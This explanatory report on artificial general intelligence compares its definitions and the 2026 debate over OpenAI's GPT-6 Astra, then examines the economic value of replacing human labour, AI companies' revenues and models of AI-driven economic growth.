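# Artificial general intelligence: the economic case for building it, its feasibility, and estimates of when it will arrive

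## What counts as general AI, and what an arrival date measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. The word "general" distinguishes it from programs that do one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, says that many of the largest AI organisations hope to achieve AGI within a decade. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on automated arms production, but it drew almost no notice. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, traces its wider use to researchers who needed a book title in the early 2000s. "Artificial intelligence" by then covered even voice guides in shopping centres, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested adding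 "general".

People who expect AGI soon usually argue that a machine able to do most cognitive work would be worth an enormous amount, because employers now pay wages for that work. They also argue that such a machine is possible, and that a large company or a state could obtain the chips, electricity, data and money needed to build it. They conclude that somebody will pursue it and that it will arrive by a date one can estimate. Any of these premises could be false even if the others are true. However valuable AGI would be, it will not arrive if nobody knows how to build it or can afford to. Even if all the premises are true, they show only that AGI will arrive eventually, and estimating a date also requires a numerical estimate of the speed of progress.

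The argument also fails if "AGI" changes meaning partway through. Claims about its economic value usually concern a system that could take over whole jobs, while claims about how close it is often rest on exam questions and puzzles. A company could build a system that passes these tests in 2028 and still wait years for the revenue expected from one that can take over whole jobs.

### The main tests

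The best-known test is in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must handle many kinds of work without a person directing each step. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and the researchers checked, notes that the definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". The result depends on whether one counts jobs, hours or wages, and on whether manual work is included. Software that outperformed every office worker but could do no manual work might meet the definition in a country where most people work in offices, but not in one where most people farm. OpenAI has not made the wording more precise since 2018, the charter's date according to heise online's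 *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The chief executive's April 2026 restatement of the company's principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), kept AGI in the mission but did not define it.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, uses two stricter tests. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Researchers surveyed in 2023 put the two 69 years apart, even though they look nearly equivalent, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Neither test requires anyone to use the machines. Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as including deployment, but its definition covers only what machines could do, so an economy could meet it with every human still at work. An older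 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used HLMI to mean something much easier, a machine that can do most professions about as well as a typical person. A forecast date for HLMI is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modellers often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The definition depends only on the AI's effects, so many narrow systems could meet it together. A single machine with every human mental ability could still fall short if its effects were too small. Genewein and colleagues allow for this possibility when they write that AGI may turn out to matter no more than the internet or the smartphone.

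Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went to psychology instead. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they measure this with tasks adapted from the tests that psychologists give to people. The tasks fall into ten domains:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
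- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each domain carries 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. By this measure, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The test excludes by design physical skills and economically valuable specialist knowledge, so a full score would not show that a system could do a tax lawyer's job. The equal weighting is also a choice, and it means that a system unable to store new memories could still score 90%, even though it would retain nothing it learned on the job.

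Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues (2024), replaces the single threshold with a grid. It classifies systems by breadth, which is narrow or general, and by performance, which rises from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman". Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, shows why it helps to separate the two by comparing a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The drawback is that no one can use the grid to say when AGI will arrive without first choosing a level and a set of tasks to sample.

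### Existence, deployment and economic change

Forecasters who agree on a test can still be predicting the dates of different events. A capability first exists when one system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Firms then deploy it by working it into their products and routines. Changes in productivity and employment large enough for economists to see come later, if at all. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will exist, while economists tend to forecast its effect on the economy.

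In autumn 2026, some AI capabilities existed before most people could use them. OpenAI said that an internal model, more capable than any it had released, had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that the company also limited the most dangerous hacking abilities of its new public model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of vetted users.

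A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on labour before 2045 can both be correct. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory has a system that does most office work better than people. At first the system is scarce and expensive, and security rules restrict who can use it. Firms then have to redesign jobs around it, settle who is liable for its mistakes and replace software it cannot work with. The effect on employment could therefore become clear only in 2045. That fifteen-year delay would be shorter than the one for electricity, when productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after the first adoption.

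AI may well spread faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, although signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. A sufficiently capable system could also help with its own deployment, but there is no precedent to check this against. The two forecasts are therefore compatible, though this doesn't mean that both are likely.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

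OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied, according to 虎嗅网, that the term no longer had a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. But his own opinion was that "we're there". On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that trained the model, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists many benchmark scores but does not claim that the model is AGI.

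The argument started mainly over one of those scores, from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the nonprofit ARC Prize that puts a system into unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. ARC Prize's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra a score of 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. The lower score comes from a standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from a harness that let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. In that setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

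ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, having said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and most human skills lack the fixed rules and closed-ended goals of its games. The two harnesses raise the harder question of how much of the surrounding software belongs to the "system" under test. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, although a person playing these games never has to choose which of their thoughts to keep.

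Astra partly meets the charter's test but has not been shown to pass it. Once it has a goal, it can fill in forms, build a website or troubleshoot software largely alone, and Business Standard judges that it comes closer to the autonomy in OpenAI's definition than any earlier model from the company. It is weaker on breadth. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra scored 41.4% on a benchmark of multi-step business workflows. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it ranked well below its predecessor on an independent benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Neither result measures what the charter's test depends on, which is the share of economically valuable work at which Astra outperforms the people who now do it.

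Whether HLMI has arrived is easier to judge, because a single task that machines cannot do is enough to show that it hasn't. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had completed with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, answered that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. LeCun also complained that fully autonomous driving does not exist. His critics had a reply to this, since driverless cars already carry paying passengers, but they had no reply to his point about robots.

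HLMI requires machines to be cheaper as well as better, and Astra can fail the cost requirement even where it does well. Its best run with the standard harness cost $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished. Even at the full $18 a game, the same money would have paid for about 1,450 human attempts, many times the number of games in the set.

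On the ten-domain test, GPT-5 lost more points on storing long-term memories than on anything else, scoring zero out of ten. Astra can keep notes during a long coding job and search its earlier work, but 虎嗅网 reports that the shorthand it invents for one game is gone by the next. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the test to measure the underlying ability, not strategies that compensate for its absence, so Astra's searchable notes would probably earn few points.

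Transformative AI is the standard that AI has most clearly not met, because it requires change on the scale of an industrial revolution. The effects reported in autumn 2026, such as employment 19% below expectation among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, may be serious for the people affected but are far smaller than that.

Expert opinions differ even more widely. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first language models, because mastering language made an unlimited range of tasks possible. Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, counters that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the day the model launched, that he expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He and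 the policy researcher Miles Brundage have a list of ten achievements, and achieving eight of them would count as strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) puts Marcus's estimate for Astra at one or two.

Newer models have not settled the question. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against his own standard, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He concludes that the model "almost" meets it, and concedes that the standard leaves out most actual jobs.

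Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about Astra and still disagree, because one is asking whether the system is general and the other how efficiently it learns. Their dispute therefore does not prove that AGI has not arrived. 虎嗅网 concludes that it does, on the grounds that a real arrival would end the argument.

### Reading a 50% date

Forecasters usually give an arrival date as the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that a system will have met a stated test. It need not be the most likely single year. Two forecasters can both give 2040 and still disagree widely about the chances of earlier or later arrival. One might put the chance at 5% by 2030 and 95% by 2050, while the other puts it at 30% by 2030 and only 60% by 2050, with much of the remaining 40% on "never". A government that believed the second forecaster would have far more reason to prepare immediately.

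Many such dates start from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model is a very large collection of numbers, which training repeatedly adjusts as the model processes data. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind estimate that compute for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the past decade. Each year, computation per dollar rose about 1.5 times and spending on chips about 2.5 times. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly three each year. Multiplying these three factors gives about 11, which the researchers round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute".

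Forecasters like compute because it has grown steadily and they can measure it. But Sarma and colleagues warn that compute alone does not determine what a model can do. A growth curve can show when a company will be able to afford a training run of a given size, but forecasters still have to judge how large a run it would take to meet the charter's test or reach HLMI.

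## What replacing human labour would be worth, and to whom

People around the world earn about $65 trillion a year from their work, slightly more than half of world income. In the economic argument for AGI, this sum is the potential market. The argument depends on a general system being able to do much of the work at a lower cost than the people who do it now, and on its builder keeping part of the difference. Keep the Future Human, an online essay that opposes the race to build AGI, says that AGI could replace workers one for one, and that capturing even a fraction of the world's labour costs would bring in trillions of dollars a year.

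Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, quote the prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 share sale, which predicts that AI will transform every sector more than industrialisation or electricity did. Such predictions also help AI companies raise money. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that presenting AGI as always about to arrive serves to justify further spending on data and computing. This is a good reason to check the arithmetic, though it doesn't show that it's wrong.

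### The size of the wage bill

The International Monetary Fund projects world output of $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, put labour's share of world income at 52.4% in 2024. Applying that share to the 2026 projection gives about $65 trillion in labour income.

An AI company could compete for only part of this money. The ILO's figure includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labour, and a farmer who works her own land has no employer who might replace her. Much of the rest pays for physical work, and automating that work would also require capable and affordable robots. But the five largest economies produce more than 55% of world output, so a company could reach a large part of the wage bill by selling in only a few countries.

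Labour's share of income was already falling before AI could have had much effect. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports that labour income grew by 53% over the period the ILO studied, about five percentage points less than productivity. According to Human Resources Online's *Global labour income share continues to decline*, nearly 40% of the fall came between 2020 and 2022. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and the ILO names the pandemic as a key cause. But the ILO warns that generative AI could push the share down further unless governments intervene.

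### A trillion-dollar bet

Suppose that AGI could do work that now earns $60 trillion a year, and that its builder keeps 1% of this, or $600 billion, as annual profit. Investors value future profits less than present ones because they can invest money they already have. At a discount rate of 10%, a profit that continues forever is worth ten times its annual amount, so this one is worth $6 trillion today. An attempt costing $1 trillion is therefore worth more than it costs, on average, if the chance of success exceeds one in six.

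The value of the investment depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If the same profits begin ten years later, they are worth only $2.3 trillion today, because each year of waiting divides their value by 1.1. The attempt then needs a 43% chance of success to break even. After a twenty-year delay, the profits are worth about $0.9 trillion, and the investor loses money even if success is certain. So someone who is sure that AGI will come and be enormously profitable may still have no reason to pay for it now.

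The calculation assumes that the investor spends the whole trillion at the start. A company that can spend in stages, and stop if the early results are poor, can accept worse odds.

The result is just as sensitive to the 1% share. A builder who kept a tenth of that share would earn $60 billion a year, worth $600 billion in total, and would never recover its $1 trillion. To do so, it would need at least $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once agreed on a definition of AGI that uses the same figure. The AI Now Institute describes that definition as AI that can create $100 billion in profits.

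### How much of the work, and at what cost

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much American work current models could speed up. It uses a US Department of Labor list of 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. A language model simulated workers doing these tasks with a chatbot, broke each task into steps, and estimated how long each step would take with and without help. By this estimate, current models could save substantial time on at least half of the tasks in 47% of occupations.

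These potential time savings are some way from replacing workers. The researchers stress that they would not necessarily raise productivity or eliminate jobs, and the estimates come from simulating workers rather than timing real ones. The simulation also covers only chatbots. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks largely by themselves, could save more.

Anthropic's statistics show little use of Claude for 79% of the tasks where Wan and colleagues predict substantial savings. Some work needs a physical presence, but otherwise the main obstacles are privacy rules and proprietary systems. A model can't process an insurance claim if it isn't allowed to see the customer's file, and a more intelligent model would face the same restriction.

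Even where a model can do the work, an employer saves money only if the whole cost is lower than the worker's. The whole cost includes checking the output and paying for mistakes:

running cost + checking cost + (extra chance of a mistake × cost of the mistake) < cost of the worker

Suppose a task takes an accountant two hours at $40 an hour, or $80. A model does it for $5, and a colleague checks the result in half an hour, which costs another $20. But the model is 5 percentage points more likely than the accountant to make a serious mistake that nobody catches. If such a mistake costs $600, the extra mistakes add an average of $30 per task, for a total of $55, so the employer should use the model. If the mistake costs $1,500, they add $75, for a total of $100, so the accountant should keep the task. Even if the model were free, checking and mistakes would cost $95, which is still more than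 the accountant.

The running cost has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate differ. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), the research group Epoch AI found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., November 2025) instead measured the cost of running the benchmarks, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of only five to ten a year.

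One reason for the difference is that newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If each token costs a tenth as much but the model uses five times as many, the bill only halves. Employers care about the cost of a finished task, so the slower estimate is more useful to them. Even if that cost falls only fivefold each year, a task that costs $100 today would cost 80 cents in three years.

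These trends describe abilities that models already have. New abilities can be expensive, as Astra's game-playing was. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic warned investors that its agents need more computing power. The first AGI might therefore cost more than the people it could replace, then become much cheaper than them within a few years. AGI would then arrive earlier by a test that requires only ability than by HLMI, which also requires machines to be cheaper than people.

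### Why today's wages are a poor guide to revenue

Employers pay today's wages because they have no close substitute for the people they hire. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $50,000 a year and an AI system that can do her job costs $5,000 a year to run. If only one company sells such a system, it might be able to charge $49,000 if her wage stayed the same, but she may accept $30,000 rather than lose her job, and the company would then have to charge less than that. If two companies sell equally good systems, each can win customers by undercutting the other until the price is close to $5,000. The AI industry's revenue from the job is then about a tenth of the bookkeeper's original wage.

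Lower prices can also increase demand. If a service becomes 90% cheaper and people buy more than ten times as much of it, total spending on it rises. This is unlikely for bookkeeping, since a firm needs to do its accounts only once. It is more plausible for tutoring or legal advice, which many people want but can't afford. Today's wages are therefore not a strict upper limit on what AI companies could earn, especially if AI made the whole economy grow faster.

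The employer's saving also differs from the gain to society. If the bookkeeper finds another job in which she produces $50,000 of value, the economy gains that output for $5,000 of computing. If she never works again, the economy produces what it did before but has spent $5,000 on computing. Her employer or its customers are $45,000 better off, while she has lost $50,000 and gained free time. The AI company earns the same profit in both cases.

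Some customers also want a person to do the work. Chess programs have been stronger than the best human players for decades, but people still watch human tournaments. Parents may want a human nanny, and defendants may want a human judge, even if a machine would perform as well. We can't easily estimate how much of the wage bill this preference protects, because for most jobs nobody has yet had the choice between a person and an equally good machine. The amount could grow, since people who spend less on everything else would have more money for human services.

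### What AI companies earn now

Businesses already pay large sums for AI that can't replace whole jobs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. *Keep the Future Human* claims that companies will pay thousands of dollars a year to replace a worker but not for tools that make one more productive. The spending fits poorly with that claim but doesn't refute it, because a large firm may spread $100,000 over thousands of employees.

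Anthropic's prospectus gives its actual revenue. OpenAI is still private, so most of its numbers come from leaks, such as the copy of its audited 2025 results cited in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors). More recent figures are mostly run rates, which scale up the revenue of a recent period to a whole year. That period may be a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*). The run rates in the table are unaudited. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes from its updated filing, as reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

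| Company | Period | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2024 | $386 million | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | Financial Express |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | Nolan |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | $81 billion (run rate) | NDTV Profit |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | capefearadvisors |
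| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | $50 billion (run rate) | Forlini |

The two run rates are not directly comparable. When a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). In September, news outlets reported a run rate of $70 billion for OpenAI, but that figure turned out to be an attempt to apply Anthropic's method. By OpenAI's own method, the run rate was $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, some 20% below the company's internal target.

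The run rates total $131 billion, or about 0.2% of $60 trillion. The builder in the investment example earns more than four times that in profit, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have to pay large costs out of their revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. The company calculates a profit of $1.6 billion for the same period, but only by excluding employees' pay in shares and some charitable contributions. OpenAI's operating loss in 2025 was $20.92 billion, considerably more than its revenue.

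### Who keeps the gain

Much of what customers pay AI companies goes to those companies' suppliers. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors, which is more than OpenAI received from all its customers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it depends on companies that are also its rivals.

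Competition passes another part of the gain to buyers. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have cut the prices of some models, and that Chinese companies are becoming stronger competitors. Google's Neon model has been gaining market share since late November, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December.

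Open-weight models put especially strong downward pressure on prices. Their developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it and sell access without paying for the training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best closed ones. That estimate is based on benchmark scores, and the gap may be longer for messy, real-world work.

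A short lead could make the trillion-dollar investment lose money even if it were certain to succeed. If rivals catch up after one year and compete the profit away, the builder earns at most $600 billion, worth about $550 billion at the time of the investment. A five-year lead is worth $2.3 trillion, so the investment needs a 44% chance of success to break even. If that five-year lead starts only after a ten-year wait, it is worth less than the trillion dollars invested.

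Historical evidence suggests that inventors usually keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Even that share of AGI's value could be enough. If AGI saved its buyers $30 trillion a year, 2.2% would be $660 billion, slightly more than the profit in the example. But Nordhaus's figure is an average across the economy, and a builder whose rivals were three months behind might keep much less.

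An AI company could keep some of its profit after losing its technical lead. A rival with an equally good model would still need enough chips and electricity to serve customers, and while computing capacity is scarce, companies that have secured it can charge more than their costs. Customers may also stay with a supplier they trust, or one whose system they have already connected to their own software.

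Anthropic's results are an early indication of how much. The brokerage Ashika, cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question*, calculated that the company earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Ashika puts break-even at $1.20 to $1.25, under its own assumptions, and expects the ratio to fall further in early 2027, when new data centres open before there is enough demand to fill them.

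## Whether general AI would speed up economic growth

Economists' and AI researchers' forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap to disagreement over how much the work that machines can't do will hold back the rest of the economy.

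### Why growth could accelerate

Economists often describe an economy's output with this formula:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, and L is labour. A is the level of technology, which determines how much output a given amount of capital and labour produces. The exponent α is about 0.3 in rich countries. Doubling capital while keeping the same number of workers raises output by only 23%, because 2 to the power of 0.3 is about 1.23. The next doubling takes twice as much investment and again adds only 23%. Investment alone can't keep growth going, because nobody can build more workers to use the extra machines.

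AI that could do any job would remove this limit. Companies could build digital workers as they now build machines, and doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The return on investment then stops falling, and the growth rate depends on how much people save:

growth rate = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of capital and digital workers − yearly wear

Suppose that each dollar invested produces 50 cents of output a year and that 5% of the capital stock wears out each year. The economy then grows by 5% a year if people save 20% of output, and by 15% if they save 40%.

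Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, calculated what it would take to reach 30% a year, about ten times the recent average. At that rate, output doubles in less than three years. Using American figures, and ignoring wear, they found that a digital worker must cost no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the saving rate. They estimated the cost at $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past. But their estimate assumes that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations per second. If it takes ten times as many, which is also within the range of expert estimates, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. The estimate also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put an advanced industrial robot at about $100,000, and if every digital worker needed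 one, the required saving rate would be 83%. Both computing and robots may become much cheaper, so these costs may only delay the acceleration.

AI could also do research, which would raise productivity (A). New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that doubling the resources spent on research eventually raises A by only about 25%. An economy that doubled its capital, labour and research would still end up with about 2.5 times the output. It could then invest more in all three, so its growth rate would keep rising. This holds as long as doubling capital and labour alone raises output by more than 60%.

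Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) argues that for most of human history, a richer economy could feed more people, who had more ideas, which made the economy richer still. This loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and digital workers could restore it. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson put the chance of growth above 30% a year this century at 30%, if somebody develops sufficiently advanced AI. They think the odds are about even that both widespread automation and such growth will happen by 2100. These numbers are the forecasters' personal judgements and don't follow from the formulas.

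### Epoch AI's simulation

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts these mechanisms into a computer model of the world economy. In the model, spending on chips and research increases the supply of computing power, and more computing power lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, part of which pays for still more computing power. Modeled growth during the period of automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year.

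Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks, and 30% a year once it can do roughly 50–70%. They also tested more pessimistic assumptions: investors are unsure how far automation can go, AI developers capture only part of the benefits of their research, and workers who lose their jobs never move to other tasks. Under these assumptions, growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

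The model's standard settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which its builders, Potlogea and Ho, call extremely unlikely. They also imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. Potlogea and Ho take this partly as a sign that the world is investing too little. But investors, who spend only a small fraction of that amount, may also know of obstacles that the model leaves out.

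The technical paper *GATE* (2025) lists several simplifications that could make its model overstate growth. In the model, training data never runs short, and manual work is treated the same as cognitive work, so software can eventually do a plumber's job without a robot. The model also counts a task as automated once AI could do it, whether or not any employer uses AI for it. Other omissions could make the model understate growth, since it includes no technological progress outside AI. Epoch AI advises readers to use the results to understand how the mechanisms interact and to ignore the exact numbers.

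### Bottleneck tasks

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the main counterargument in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Much of the economy consists of tasks that depend on one another, so a task that stays slow or costly limits output no matter how cheap the others become. For example, a hospital would still need nurses at night even if its paperwork cost nothing.

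Economists measure this dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 1 or higher, an unlimited amount of one task makes output unlimited. If it is below 1, output stays finite as long as any task remains scarce.

At an elasticity of one half, output behaves like the average speed of a car on a road divided into equal stretches, one for each task. If half of the road takes no time, the journey takes half as long, so the average speed doubles. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few tasks: making half of all tasks free only doubles output, while making nine tenths free raises it tenfold and making 99% free raises it a hundredfold.

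This calculation assumes that the people and machines that used to do the free tasks now do nothing. Erdil and Besiroglu work out what happens if those people and machines all move to the remaining tasks. When half the tasks are free, the other half get twice as many people and machines, and output rises fourfold instead of doubling. When nine tenths are free, output rises a hundredfold.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies the first version to the American economy. Software makes up about 2% of output, so at an elasticity of one half, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all cognitive labour makes up about a third of output. The table shows how much output would rise if that work became free. The figures that assume displaced workers stay idle are Jones and Tonetti's. The others follow from Erdil and Besiroglu's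 assumption that all displaced workers move to the remaining work and are as productive as the people already doing it.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if freed workers stay idle | Gain if they move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 125% |
| 0.75 | 238% | 406% |

The gain would at first be closer to the lower figure, because an accountant who retrains as an electrician won't match an experienced electrician in her first year. It should move towards the higher figure over a few decades, as young people choose different careers.

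Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, while GATE's standard setting is equivalent to about 0.6. Erdil and Besiroglu cite studies with estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but those studies measured how easily capital replaces labour. Some of that replacement happens when firms give whole tasks to machines, which Jones and Tonetti count separately, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower. Nobody has observed that elasticity in an economy where a large share of tasks suddenly became free.

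The historical record is better evidence for bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest article on the subject, notes that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate for long. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) attributes this gap to people still having to decide which calculation to run and which hypothesis to test.

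Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. That automation took 73 years, while the automation in GATE takes about a decade. The task figures are also shaky, because they come from asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when. In Jones and Tonetti's main estimate, machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half the rate ChatGPT gave, that figure falls to 0.1 percentage points.

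Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth, in a paper still marked preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than without any acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this faster scenario, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so the model is no longer a usable description by then. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will arrive sooner than even the faster scenario assumes, and expects growth of at least 30% by 2040.

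So the bottleneck argument does not rule out explosive growth. Aghion and his co-authors accept that it could follow if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. According to the argument, the outcome depends on the last tasks left to automate, which may be the hardest. An AI that does most cognitive work might count as AGI and still leave growth limited by physical work, such as electrical installation.

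### Assistive tools and autonomous agents

Growth may also depend on whether AI helps workers or replaces them. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme cases between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but never works alone. In "Agent World", AI systems do jobs and research by themselves, and companies can add more of them by buying more computing power. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions.

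| Scenario | Average annual growth | Median annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few extreme runs account for much of this difference. If each economy grew at its median rate for twenty years, Agent World's would end up only about 65% larger. In about 2% of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

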